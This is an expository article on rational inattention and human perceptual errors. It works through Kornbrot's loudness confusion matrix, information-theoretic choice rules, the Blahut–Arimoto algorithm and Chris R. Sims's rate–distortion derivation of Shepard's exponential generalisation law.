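# Rational inattention and systematic perceptual errors: the Sims account and its rivals

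## Perceptual errors, generalisation gradients and information

Rational inattention is the theory that people choose what to learn so as to maximise their expected payoff, given either a limit on how much information they can take in or a penalty for taking it in. The theory models a person as a communication channel, like a telephone line, with limited capacity. Such a person's mistakes follow a pattern that depends on how common each thing is, how serious each mistake is and how much information the channel can carry. The economist Christopher A. Sims founded the theory in papers of 1998 and 2003. Chris R. Sims, a cognitive scientist, applied much the same mathematics to perception in 2016 and 2018, and used it to explain why confusion between stimuli falls exponentially as the stimuli become less alike. Other researchers explain many of the same errors differently. Much of the evidence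 comes from simple tasks in which someone sees or hears something and reports what it was.

### Eight tones and eight keys

In *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model*, Kornbrot (1978) ran a typical task of this kind. Two Columbia undergraduates sat in a soundproofed booth and heard one-second bursts of a pure tone at eight loudnesses, spaced half a decibel apart. They identified each tone on a touch-tone telephone keypad, from 1 for the softest to 8 for the loudest. A display then showed the correct number and the points won or lost. The points were converted into money at the end.

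Kornbrot had picked these two out of ten applicants because they did best in a training session. Even so, the listener D.P. was right on only 638 of 2,015 trials, or 32%, where guessing would give 12.5%. These are D.P.'s answers in full:

| Tone | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 | Key 5 | Key 6 | Key 7 | Key 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (softest) | 133 | 56 | 33 | 19 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
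| 2 | 59 | 71 | 61 | 34 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 39 | 46 | 72 | 42 | 23 | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 31 | 40 | 55 | 32 | 50 | 29 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 41 | 55 | 45 | 45 | 16 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 23 | 45 | 67 | 68 | 36 |
| 7 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 19 | 28 | 56 | 82 | 57 |
| 8 (loudest) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 16 | 49 | 72 | 103 |

Psychologists call such a table a confusion matrix. It gives how often each stimulus receives each response, with the correct answers on the diagonal.

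Reading down the column for key 1 gives a generalisation gradient, the curve showing how a response to one stimulus weakens as other stimuli become less like it. D.P. pressed key 1 on 53% of the trials with tone 1, 24% of those with tone 2, 16% with tone 3 and 4% with tone 4, and almost never after that. A raw column has a flaw, though. Someone who simply likes pressing key 1 will have a high column whatever the tones sound like. The cognitive scientist Roger Shepard therefore used a measure that combines both directions of confusion:

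G(x, y) = √[ p(y|x) · p(x|y) / ( p(x|x) · p(y|y) ) ]

Here p(y|x) is the share of trials with stimulus x on which the person gives the response belonging to y. If a preference for a key multiplies its probability by a constant, the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. For D.P., the measure between tone 1 and each of tones 2 to 6 is 0.59, 0.37, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.02. These values do not shrink by the same factor at each step, as an exponential curve would, although the values for the most distant tones rest on a handful of trials. But the steps are measured in half-decibels, and Shepard's law of exponential generalisation concerns distance in a "psychological space" whose units need not be decibels.

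Many experiments allow only two responses, and their results are usually shown as a psychometric curve, which plots the probability of one response against the strength of the stimulus. D.P.'s data yield such a curve if keys 5 to 8 count as "loud". The shares of loud answers for tones 1 to 8 are then 4%, 10%, 20%, 46%, 65%, 85%, 88% and 96%.

The smoothness of such curves rules out a common economic model of limited knowledge, the partition. In this model, a person sorts the possible states into bins, always knows the right bin and cannot tell apart the states within it. The curve would then be a staircase, with perfect discrimination between bins and none within them. Woodford (2012) makes this objection in *Inattentive Valuation and Reference-Dependent Choice*, noting that one of the most elementary findings of psychophysics is that people respond randomly when two stimuli are similar,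 with probabilities that change gradually. A theory of perceptual error therefore has to give a full confusion matrix, containing the probabilities of each response to each stimulus.

### Three meanings of "systematic"

D.P.'s errors are plainly systematic, but the word can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Systematic error can mean average bias, where the mean response differs from the truth. D.P.'s answers average 1.9 for tone 1 and 6.9 for tone 8, so they lean towards the middle at both ends. The keypad forces some of that lean, since a listener who misjudges the softest tone has no key below 1 to press. The claim that an observer with limited capacity should lean towards common states is about average bias. So are many results from efficient coding in the narrow sense, a family of models in which limited sensory precision is allocated to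 stimuli according to how often they occur.

"Systematic" can also refer to the pattern of confusions, or which stimuli a person mistakes for which. A listener who mistook each tone equally often for the one above and the one below would have no average bias in the middle of the range, but their confusions would follow a very regular pattern. The debate over whether and why generalisation gradients are exponential is about this pattern, as is the puzzle of why people confuse neighbouring stimuli even when all errors are penalised equally.

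Payoff dependence is a separate effect, and an experimenter needs at least two payoff schemes to detect it. Kornbrot used two. In her neutral condition, a correct answer earned 10 points and any error lost 2. In her biased condition, a correct answer still earned 10, but an overestimate lost 9 and an underestimate lost only 1. Across the two listeners, her tables show that overestimates fell from 34% of all answers in the neutral condition to 13% in the biased one, while underestimates rose from 33% to 56%. The direction of the errors changed, but the share of correct answers hardly did (33% against 31%). Whether higher stakes also make people more accurate is a further question. Payoffs also matter in the dispute over lapses, which are errors on trials so easy that sensory noise cannot account for them.

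### Entropy and mutual information

To speak of a limit on what someone can take in, one needs a quantity to limit. Both Simses use the one that the mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. It starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain someone is about the state X before any signal arrives:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. Eight equally likely tones have an entropy of 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them. If one tone came up nearly every time, the entropy would be close to zero, because there would be little uncertainty about which tone would occur.

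Mutual information is the average reduction in that uncertainty which a signal or a response Y provides:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the entropy that remains, on average, once Y is known. Take a task with two equally likely stimuli and an observer who is right 75% of the time on each. Beforehand the uncertainty is 1 bit. After a response, the stimulus it names has probability 0.75 and the other 0.25, so the remaining uncertainty is

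−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.811 bits

The mutual information is therefore about 0.19 bits, less than a fifth of the information needed to be right every time. Three quarters of the answers are right, but guessing alone would have been right half the time.

Accuracy alone does not determine how much information the responses carry. Suppose another observer always recognises stimulus A but calls B correctly only half the time. That is also 75% correct overall, but the responses now carry 0.31 bits, because an answer of "B" leaves no doubt about the stimulus. Two people with the same score can use a limited channel quite differently, which is why the theories require the whole confusion matrix and not just the percentage correct. Applied to D.P.'s table, the formula gives about 0.58 bits out of a possible 3. That is less than the 1 bit D.P. would have conveyed by reporting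 only whether each tone was in the soft or the loud half, without error.

Capacity is an upper limit on the mutual information between state and response. D.P. transmitted 0.58 bits, so the listener's capacity for this task is at least that much and could be higher.

The case for using Shannon's measure is partly practical. Sims (2006) explains in *Rational Inattention* that the measure follows from a few reasonable axioms, but that its popularity owes more to how well it works for physical channels, whose capacity in bits per second is the same whether they carry music, text or spreadsheets. He illustrates its limits with a drug company's chief executive, who might approve a clinical trial, commission a focus group on two packages or step outside to see if it is raining. If the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, each of these yields exactly one bit, but nobody would price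 them the same. The measure suits information that is already in front of a person who has to notice and use it, but it is a poor guide to the cost of investigations that someone has to pay for and carry out.

### Losses and fixed noise

Determining which errors a person should make requires a loss function as well as a limit on information. The loss function, L(x, y), specifies how bad it is to respond y when the stimulus is x. One can express Kornbrot's payoffs as losses by subtracting each from the 10 points given for a correct answer. In the neutral condition, L is 0 for a correct answer and 12 for any error. In the biased condition, it is 0 for a correct answer, 19 for an overestimate and 11 for an underestimate. Neither condition's losses depend on how many keys off the answer is. Loss, which depends on the answer given, is distinct from information cost, which is the effort or time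 needed to get a more informative signal.

The standard way to think about such data in psychology is signal detection theory, in which an observer receives a signal of fixed noisiness and then chooses the best response to it. Each stimulus produces a spread of possible inner impressions, and errors arise where the spreads of two stimuli overlap. In the simplest two-stimulus version the spreads are normal curves of equal width, and an unbiased observer who is right 75% of the time has curves whose centres lie about 1.35 standard deviations apart. The observer then sets a criterion. With no loss for correct answers, the best rule is to answer "B" whenever the impression r satisfies

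p(r|B) / p(r|A) > [ p(A) · L(A, B) ] / [ p(B) · L(B, A) ]

If A becomes more common, or mistaking A for B has worse consequences, the right-hand side rises and the observer needs stronger evidence before saying "B". The assumption of noise has experimental support. Woodford cites recordings by Britten and colleagues from single neurons in monkeys. Random variation in the neurons' responses could explain how often the animals misjudged the stimulus.

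Signal detection theory already accounts for much of payoff dependence. A listener who hears the tones as before can still avoid overestimates by moving the boundaries between the keys. Kornbrot fitted L. L. Thurstone's older model of the same family, with seven parameters for the positions of the tones and seven for the boundaries, and found no significant departure from it in either payoff condition. The change in her listeners' errors therefore does not prove that payoffs changed what they heard.

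### The two Simses

Signal detection theory treats the noise as fixed. Christopher A. Sims and Chris R. Sims both derive it by optimising under a limit on mutual information. Within that limit, the person or perceptual system can be precise about some things and vague about others.

Christopher A. Sims, a Princeton economist and Nobel laureate, died in March 2026 (Princeton University Department of Economics, *First Annual Alumni Conference Honoring Chris Sims*). He turned to information theory because of a puzzle in macroeconomics. Prices and quantities respond slowly and smoothly to changes in other variables, while their own paths are jagged. Models with costs of changing prices or plans could reproduce this pattern only with elaborate additions. In "Stickiness", presented in November 1997 and published in 1998, he suggested that a more promising approach might start from people's limited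 capacity to process information, and he sketched the implications (abstract on *Chris Sims's Page*). *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) developed the idea more fully, with actions that can depend on observations only through a channel of finite capacity. He found that this constraint can have much the same effect in a model as a cost of adjustment. His 2006 paper stresses that people choose the form of their uncertainty as well as its amount, a point many applications had skipped. In its savings example, a person who is unsure of their wealth chooses a joint probability distribution of spending and wealth rather than a level of spending.

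Chris R. Sims's *Rate-distortion theory and human perception* (2016) applied the branch of Shannon's theory that deals with the best use of a limited channel to visual working memory and to absolute identification, the type of task that D.P. performed. His *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018) proposed the rate–distortion account, in which a generalisation gradient results from a channel that minimises expected loss at limited capacity. It reanalysed published experiments on stimuli ranging from tastes to spoken consonants, including Kornbrot's tones. Sims calls his account "efficient coding", so it is easily confused with the narrower models of that name.

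The two problems are mathematically nearly identical. In Christopher A. Sims's version, an agent chooses response probabilities p(y|x) to maximise expected payoff, subject to I(X; Y) ≤ C, where C is the capacity. In Chris R. Sims's version, the response probabilities of a perceptual channel minimise expected loss under the same constraint. If the loss is the payoff with its sign reversed, the two problems have the same solution.

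Rational inattention in economics and Chris R. Sims's account of perception differ in what they set out to explain and in where the objective comes from. An economist first specifies the payoff, as a utility function or a schedule of prizes, and then asks what behaviour follows. Sims usually can't start this way, because nobody knows how harmful it is for a perceptual system to mistake one musical timbre for another. He instead estimates the loss function from the confusion matrix by Bayesian inference, so one of his theory's main components comes from the same data the theory has to explain.

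## How limited capacity produces systematic errors

The problem that the two Simses share has an explicit solution once the payoffs are specified. It predicts that estimates will lean towards the average and, in one version, that people will sometimes ignore a rare state altogether.

### A limit or a price

Let u(x, y) be the payoff from giving response y in state x. It is the loss L(x, y) with its sign reversed, give or take a constant for each state. In the version that Christopher A. Sims published in 2003, capacity is fixed. The agent chooses the response probabilities p(y|x) to

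maximise Σ p(x) p(y|x) u(x, y), subject to I(X; Y) ≤ C

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and responses. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, instead let the agent take in as much information as it likes, at a price of k per unit:

maximise Σ p(x) p(y|x) u(x, y) − k · I(X; Y)

This is the Shannon model. With natural logarithms, k is the price of one nat, in the same units as the payoffs.

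Matějka and McKay's agent first designs a signal and then picks the response with the highest expected payoff given that signal. They prove that an optimal agent never has two different signals leading to the same response, because distinguishing them would add to the information cost without changing the response. Each response therefore corresponds to a single belief, and the model can be written in terms of response probabilities alone. To justify basing the information cost on entropy, they imagine an agent who learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a constant cost per question. The expected number of questions is then proportional to the reduction in entropy.

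Within a single task, the two versions predict the same behaviour. When a capacity limit binds, its shadow price is the extra payoff per unit that a little more capacity would bring. An agent with fixed capacity acts exactly like one who can process any amount of information but gives up that much payoff for each unit. The predictions differ when the task changes. If every payoff doubles and the amount given up per unit stays the same, the second agent processes more information, while the agent with fixed capacity behaves as before and only the shadow price doubles. Experiments use this difference to compare the two versions by measuring whether accuracy rises with the stakes.

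### Deriving the choice rule

Another way to write mutual information is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) ln [ p(y|x) / p(y) ]

Here p(y) is the overall frequency of response y, averaged over the states. Suppose the agent gives response y slightly more often in state x. Its expected payoff rises at the rate p(x) u(x, y), and the information it uses changes at the rate p(x) ln [ p(y|x) / p(y) ]. The probabilities in each state must still add up to one, which brings in a multiplier m(x) for each state. At the optimum, no small change can help, so

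u(x, y) − k ln [ p(y|x) / p(y) ] − m(x) = 0

Giving y more often in state x also raises its overall frequency, p(y), which enters the information cost of every other state. When one differentiates the cost, this indirect effect contributes a −1 that cancels the +1 from the direct effect, so no separate term for it appears. As Engh (2026) points out in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, the agent can therefore treat each state as a separate problem when considering small changes.

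Solving for p(y|x), and choosing m(x) so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the choice rule:

p(y|x) = p(y) exp(u(x, y)/k) / Σ p(y′) exp(u(x, y′)/k)

The sum in the denominator runs over all responses y′, so the probability of a response is proportional to its overall frequency times the exponential of its payoff divided by k. The overall frequency reflects what the agent expected before looking, and the exponential reflects what it learned afterward. When information is very easy to acquire (k is near zero), the exponential dominates and the agent almost always gives the best response. When information is very hard to acquire (k is large), the agent gives whichever response looked best beforehand.

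Only differences in payoff within a state matter, so adding a fixed bonus to every answer would change nothing. In terms of losses, the second factor is exp(−L(x, y)/k), which produces Chris R. Sims's exponential gradient.

The rule also implies that some error is unavoidable. When payoffs are finite, any response the agent ever uses has a positive probability in every state, including states where it is a bad mistake. In *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*, Csaba (2021) notes that an agent in the Shannon model never learns a payoff-relevant fact with certainty. Csaba also constructs other information costs under which the agent can.

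### Finding the overall frequencies

The rule is circular as it stands. To compute the response probabilities one needs the overall frequencies, which are averages of those same probabilities. Matějka and McKay substitute the rule into the agent's objective, which leaves a simpler problem with only the overall frequencies to choose:

maximise k Σ p(x) ln [ Σ p(y) exp(u(x, y)/k) ]

The function is concave, so a search that keeps climbing cannot get stuck on a false peak.

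The usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It starts from a guess that gives every response some probability. The choice rule turns this guess into response probabilities for each state, and averaging those over the states gives new overall frequencies, which become the next guess. Each pass multiplies the frequency of response y by

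F(y) = Σ p(x) exp(u(x, y)/k) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the denominator of the choice rule under the current guess. Responses with F above 1 become more common and those with F below 1 become rarer. At the solution, F equals 1 for every response in use and is at most 1 for every other response. Engh credits Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and John Leahy with showing that this condition is sufficient as well as necessary, and extends the result from finite lists of responses to continuous ones. Engh also explains why the algorithm works: each pass moves probability towards responses that would raise the agent's net payoff if it used them more.

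When capacity is fixed, the problem gives the capacity C but not the value of k that the algorithm needs. According to *Bregman proximal gradient method for linear optimization under entropic constraints* (2025), the usual way to find k is a one-dimensional search such as bisection. Each step of the search tries a value of k, runs the whole iteration, compares the resulting information with C and adjusts k.

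### The logit result

Suppose that nothing the agent knows beforehand distinguishes one option from another. The overall frequencies are then equal and cancel, leaving

p(y|x) = exp(u(x, y)/k) / Σ exp(u(x, y′)/k)

This is the multinomial logit, which economists widely use to model choices between separate options. It already had two standard derivations. One assumes that people evaluate each option with random noise from an extreme value distribution. The other starts from an axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, under which the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on what else is available. Matějka and McKay observe that there was no clear economic or psychological reason for the noise to have that distribution. Their derivation does not assume a noise distribution, because the randomness comes from the agent's decision about how much to find out.

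When the options do differ beforehand, the overall frequencies act as weights, and behaviour departs from the ordinary logit. The economist Gérard Debreu's well-known objection to the logit concerns a traveller who takes the bus half the time and the train half the time. If a second bus appears that differs only in colour, the logit gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the train's share falls from a half to a third. Matějka and McKay prove that a rationally inattentive traveller who knows the two buses are equivalent treats them as one option, and the train keeps its half.

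In the next version of the example, each bus is equally likely to be fast, with a payoff of 1, or slow, with a payoff of 0, while the train has a certain payoff of 1/2. If the buses' speeds have a strong enough negative correlation, a traveller who finds information costly uses all of it to choose between the buses and never takes the train, even though both buses are sometimes slow.

Adding an option can even make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which cannot happen in the ordinary logit. In another of Matějka and McKay's examples, option 1 pays 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while option 2 always pays 1/2. If state 1 is likely enough, the agent takes option 2 without gathering any information about the state. Adding an option 3 that pays a large amount in state 1 and loses as much in state 2 makes it worthwhile to find out the state. An agent who learns that it is probably state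 2 may then choose option 1, which it never chose before. An option that is attractive in only one state can therefore affect how well someone distinguishes between the two.

### Ignoring a rare state

The simplest perceptual task has two states, A and B. The agent earns r for naming the state correctly and nothing otherwise. Let r/k = 1, where k is the amount subtracted from the agent's payoff for each nat of information it processes. If the states are equally common, the logit formula applies and accuracy is e/(1 + e), or about 73%.

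Now suppose that A occurs 60% of the time. Starting from equal frequencies, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm raises the share of "A" answers to 55% after one pass, then to 58% and 61%, and it eventually settles at 72%. This problem is small enough to solve exactly by setting F to 1 for both responses. If g is the prior probability of A, the share of "A" answers is

[ g(1 + e) − 1 ] / (e − 1)

Putting that share into the choice rule gives the accuracy for each state:

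| Prior probability of A | Share of "A" answers | A identified | B identified | All answers correct | Information used (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 0.16 |
| 60% | 72% | 87% | 52% | 73% | 0.13 |
| 70% | 93% | 97% | 16% | 73% | 0.04 |
| 75% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0 |

The agent reports the common state, A, more often than it occurs, and this bias grows quickly as the prior probability of A rises. Above a prior of 73%, the agent learns nothing, always answers "A" and so misses every B.

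Overall accuracy stays at 73% until that point because, in this task, the agent is 73% sure of its answer whichever answer it gives. Csaba shows that the probability the agent assigns to a state when it gives one response, divided by the probability it assigns to that state when it gives the other, depends only on the payoff difference divided by k, and not on the prior. Changing the prior therefore changes only how often the agent ends up with each belief. The agent's probability of A is 73% when it answers A and 27% when it doesn't, and these beliefs must average out to the prior, which is impossible if the prior is above 73%. An agent that starts out 75% sure of A is already more confident than gathering information would make it, so it doesn't gather any.

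Signal detection theory also predicts a lean towards the common state, so the lean alone is not evidence for this theory over signal detection theory. Suppose an observer with fixed normal noise also scores 73% when the states are equally common. With a 60% prior on A and the best criterion, the observer identifies 83% of As and 61% of Bs. With a 75% prior, the observer still identifies 39% of Bs, because the noise has not increased and B sometimes produces an impression strong enough to overcome the prior.

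An agent with a fixed capacity would not ignore B either. If its limit is 0.16 bits, the amount the other agent acquired when the states were equally common, then with a 75% prior it still identifies 41% of the Bs and is right 83% of the time overall. Using its capacity costs nothing, so it has no reason to leave any unused. Complete neglect of a possible state therefore suggests that the agent faces a cost for information, at least in a task this simple.

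How serious the mistake is also matters. If r doubles for both states, accuracy with equal priors rises to 88%, and so does the prior above which the agent stops looking. If only the reward for identifying B rises and the reward for A stays equal to k, applying the condition on F to an agent who always answers "A" gives the reward at which B becomes worth watching for. This reward is about 1.9 times the reward for A if B occurs 10% of the time, and about 4.2 times if B occurs 1% of the time. Making B ten times rarer thus raises the required reward by a factor of only about 2.2, so a rationally inattentive animal need not overlook an uncommon predator.

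Merging states can greatly reduce the information an organism needs when there are many states. In *The evolution of lossy compression*, Marzen and DeDeo (2017) give the example of an organism that must not mistake tigers for bushes but can use a single representation for tigers and lions. They simulated environments in which the penalty for each confusion was random, and found the optimal channel numerically. If the organism could tolerate an average loss greater than the smallest penalty for any confusion, the information it needed levelled off as the number of states grew. Otherwise, the information it needed kept growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of states.

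### Shrinkage towards the mean

Many tasks ask for an estimate and not a category. Suppose the state is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and the loss is the squared error. A signal that carries R bits lowers the entropy by R on average. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, and it follows that the average variance left over after the signal cannot be smaller than

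D = σ² · 2^(−2R)

The optimal agent achieves this minimum, with normally distributed beliefs. Each extra bit divides the remaining variance by four, halving the standard deviation.

Under squared error, the best answer Y is the mean of the agent's beliefs. The true state X is then Y plus an error that averages zero whatever Y is and has variance D. Because the error is uncorrelated with Y, the variance of the answers is σ² − D, and this is also the covariance between the answers and the truth. Dividing it by the variance of X gives the slope of the average answer against the truth, 1 − D/σ². The average response to a state x is therefore

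μ + (1 − 2^(−2R)) (x − μ)

Suppose someone judges the lengths of lines that average 100 mm with a standard deviation of 20 mm. At one bit the factor is 3/4, so the average answer is 130 mm for a 140 mm line and 70 mm for a 60 mm line. At two bits the factor is 15/16, and the average answer for the 140 mm line rises to 137.5 mm. With no information, every answer is 100 mm. These errors would occur even if the response scale had no ends, whereas the ends of the scale account for at least some of the bias in D.P.'s answers to the softest and loudest tones.

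Fixed and priced capacity also predict different errors when the lines become more variable. Hébert and Woodford (2020) note in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs* that mutual information makes the cost of a normal signal proportional to the logarithm of its precision. Here the cost is (k/2) ln(σ²/D), and the sum of loss and cost is smallest at D = k/2 for any σ² above k/2. If σ² is below k/2, the agent does not look and always gives the mean. If the standard deviation of the lines doubles to 40 mm, an agent fixed at one bit still shrinks its answers by the factor 3/4, while an agent that previously chose one bit now chooses two, and its factor rises to 15/16. An experimenter could therefore tell the two apart by widening the range of stimuli, without changing the payoffs.

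The bell-shaped beliefs are specific to squared error. In Sims's two-period savings problem, a person with logarithmic utility who knew their wealth exactly would spend half of it now. With limited capacity, their beliefs about their wealth have a long upper tail, and on average they have more than twice what they spend. Sims calls this extra saving precautionary, and it grows as the penalty on information increases. *On the solution of the variational optimisation in the rational inattention framework* disputes Sims's method of solving both this problem and the quadratic one, and argues that the framework is unlikely to suit many of the objectives and distributions in economic models. That objection does not affect the shrinkage formula for normally distributed states, because the entropy argument above does not use Sims's method.

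### Who can predict the errors

The person judging lines gives answers that are right on average given the signal but biased given the line's true length. Across all the trials on which they answered 130 mm, the lines average 130 mm. Yet in the same data, their answers to 140 mm lines average 130 mm, which is 10 mm too short.

The person has only the signal to go on. If they could tell from it that an answer was likely to be 10 mm too short, they would add 10 mm. Removing the bias would increase the overall error. Stretching every answer away from 100 mm by a factor of 4/3 would make the average answer correct for every length of line, but it would also stretch the random scatter in the answers, raising the mean squared error from 100 to 133 mm².

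An experimenter who knows that the line is 140 mm long can predict that the person's answer will probably be too short, but only by using a fact the person lacks. Someone who knew only the answers and the distribution of lengths could not improve on the answers. The same is true in the two-state task. With a 60% prior, an agent who answers "A" is 73% confident and is right 73% of the time. But an experimenter who knows when the state is B can expect the agent to be wrong on about half of those trials, and on all of them if the prior is 75%.

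A plot of average error against the true stimulus can thus show a large and regular bias even when nobody could have done better with the same information. Grouping the trials by response and averaging the true values in each group tests whether people are wasting information they have. Even then, the average true value should match the response only if the loss is squared error. In Kornbrot's biased condition, overestimates were penalized more heavily than underestimates, so an unsure listener had good reason to answer low on purpose and could predict the direction of the resulting errors as well as any outsider.

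The agent also needs to know how common each state is. If the lines in an experiment are longer than those a person is used to, the person will underestimate their length on average, even among trials with the same answer. Whether such errors count as rational depends partly on whether an agent could know its own problem well enough to solve it.

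## How the cost of errors yields an exponential gradient

The choice rule for a channel with limited capacity also determines which stimuli people will confuse. Chris R. Sims used this rule to derive Shepard's law of exponential generalisation.

### Shepard's law

In 1987 Shepard proposed a universal law of generalisation, which he put forward as psychology's first law. As *Is Generalization General?* recounts, he rescaled generalisation gradients by psychological instead of physical distance, and obtained an exponential function that did not vary with the kind of stimulus or the species. In symbols,

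G(x, y) = exp[ −d(x, y) ]

where d is the psychological distance between the two stimuli, in suitable units, and G is Shepard's measure of confusion, √[ p(y|x) · p(x|y) / ( p(x|x) · p(y|y) ) ]. G is 1 for two stimuli that a person can't tell apart at all and 0 for two that the person never confuses. Under the law, each extra unit of distance multiplies G by the same factor, about 0.37.

Psychological distance can't be measured directly, so Shepard estimated it from confusions by looking for an arrangement of points in which the stimuli that people confuse more often lie closer together. This procedure uses only the rank order of the confusions, so it doesn't assume an exponential curve. But the direct distance between two points can't be longer than a route through other points (the triangle inequality), so a set of confusions can still violate the law.

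D.P., the listener in Kornbrot's loudness experiment, seems to have violated the exponential law. From tone 1 up to tone 5, the values of G between neighbouring tones are 0.59, 0.74, 0.65 and 0.66. The distance from tone 1 to tone 5 can't exceed the sum of those four steps, so under the exponential law G between tones 1 and 5 can't be lower than the product of the four values, which is 0.19. It is 0.04. D.P. pressed key 5 for tone 1 six times and key 1 for tone 5 twice. With the correct answers unchanged, D.P. would have had to make each of these confusions about 16 times to reach 0.19. The argument holds for any spacing of the tones. This is only one listener, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

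### Deriving the gradient

Sims starts from the cost of errors instead of distance. Take the choice rule from the previous section, replace the payoff with the loss (and a minus sign), and write s for −1/k:

p(y|x) = q(y) exp[ s L(x, y) ] / Z(x)

We now write q(y) for the overall frequency of response y, to distinguish it from the frequency of the stimulus with the same name. Z(x) is still the rule's denominator, and s is negative.

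Substituting this into Shepard's measure gives, under the square root,

numerator: q(y) exp[ s L(x, y) ] / Z(x) × q(x) exp[ s L(y, x) ] / Z(y)

denominator: q(x) exp[ s L(x, x) ] / Z(x) × q(y) exp[ s L(y, y) ] / Z(y)

The terms q(x), q(y), Z(x) and Z(y) each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they all cancel. What remains is

G(x, y) = exp{ (s/2) [ L(x, y) + L(y, x) − L(x, x) − L(y, y) ] }

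For an optimal channel, generalisation is an exponential function of the cost of confusing the two stimuli. This cost is averaged over the two directions of confusion and measured relative to the cost of correct answers. The derivation requires no assumptions about the shape of the noise or how common each stimulus is.

The two-state task in the previous section illustrates the cancellation. With equal priors, the agent identified each state correctly 73% of the time, so G is 0.27/0.73, or 0.37. With a 60% prior on A, the agent identified 87% of As but only 52% of Bs, so G is √[ (0.13 × 0.48) / (0.87 × 0.52) ], which is again 0.37, even though the agent answered "A" more often. The formula applies only to responses that the agent uses, because G becomes zero divided by zero if the agent never answers "B".

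If the loss is the same in both directions and correct answers cost nothing, the formula simplifies to

G(x, y) = exp[ s L(x, y) ]

If the loss is also proportional to psychological distance, the result is Shepard's law. Sims therefore treats Shepard's law as a special case of a broader law that does not require stimuli to lie in a space. For example, people may organise animals into nested categories, and the loss from a mistake may depend on how far apart two animals are in that hierarchy. Mistaking one finch for another would then carry a smaller loss than mistaking a finch for a trout.

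The broader law also allows gradients that are not exponential in distance. Suppose the loss is the squared error, as in the line-judging example, where one bit of information left a remaining variance of 100 mm². For that channel s is −1/200 per mm², and G between two lines is exp(−d²/200), where d is the difference in their lengths in millimetres. G is then 0.61 for lines 10 mm apart, 0.14 at 20 mm and 0.01 at 30 mm. This curve is exponential in the loss but bell-shaped in distance. Nosofsky (1988) reported a "Gaussian" relation between similarity and psychological distance in his identification and categorisation data, and noted that it ran counter to Shepard's law. D.P.'s confusions also fall off faster with distance than an exponential function would. Sims's law can fit both findings if the loss grows faster than distance, but because it can fit either shape of curve, it is less useful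 for predicting which one to expect.

G combines both directions of confusion, so it is the same whether the two mistakes carry losses of 3 and 1 or 2 and 2. Anyone looking for the effects of unequal losses has to use the confusion matrix.

### An older model with the same form

Psychological models had assumed exponential decay for decades. In *Stimulus and response generalization* (1957), Shepard assumed that the probability of confusing two stimuli decays exponentially with the psychological distance between them. The Luce–Shepard choice model grew out of this work and Luce's. It makes the probability of response y to stimulus x proportional to a bias towards y multiplied by the similarity between x and y, which is the same in both directions.

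Sims's choice rule has exactly this form whenever the loss is symmetric, with similarity exp[s L(x, y)] and bias q(y). In the Luce–Shepard model, the biases can take any values that fit the data. In an optimal channel, the bias towards a response must equal the overall frequency of that response, which the losses and the stimulus frequencies determine. But Sims's account allows the loss to be asymmetric, while the Luce–Shepard model requires similarity to be symmetric.

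Because the two models overlap so much, data that fit one will often fit the other. A close fit to a confusion matrix is therefore weak evidence that the observer is minimising a loss. But Sims's account offers a reason for the exponential form, and it ties the steepness of the gradient to how much information the observer transmits.

### The meaning of the slope

Engineers describe the best possible performance of a limited channel with a rate–distortion curve. For each average loss D, the curve gives the smallest rate R at which a channel can keep its average loss at or below D, where R is the mutual information between stimulus and response. Marzen and DeDeo trace such curves by finding the best channel at each value of a single parameter, which corresponds to −s here.

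The constant s is the slope of this curve. The optimal channel minimises D + kR. At the best point, a small move along the curve can't lower that sum, so dD + k dR = 0, and

dR/dD = −1/k = s

with R in nats. The number that sets how sharply confusion falls off with cost is also the amount of extra information needed to reduce the average loss by one more unit.

Take four hues (red, yellow, green and blue) placed in that order around a ring. They appear equally often, and the loss is the number of steps between the true hue and the answer. For a red stimulus, the losses for the four possible answers are 0, 1, 2 and 1. At s = −1, the exponentials are 1, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.37, which add up to 1.87. Dividing by that sum gives response probabilities of 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20. The entropy of the hue is 2 bits before the response and 1.68 bits after it, so the rate is about 0.32 bits. The same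 calculation at s = −2 gives a more accurate observer:

| | s = −1 | s = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Each neighbouring hue | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Opposite hue | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| G at one step | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| G at two steps | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Average loss (steps) | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Rate (bits) | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The second observer transmits about three times as much information and has a steeper gradient. Between these two points on the curve, the rate rises by 0.43 nats while the average loss falls by 0.30 steps. The average slope is therefore about −1.45, which lies between the two values of s because the curve gets steeper as the loss falls. Lowering the average loss by 0.01 steps takes roughly 0.01 nats at s = −1 and 0.02 nats at s = −2. At the extremes, an observer with s = 0 guesses, transmitting no information and averaging a loss of one step, while an observer with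 a very large negative s approaches perfect performance at 2 bits.

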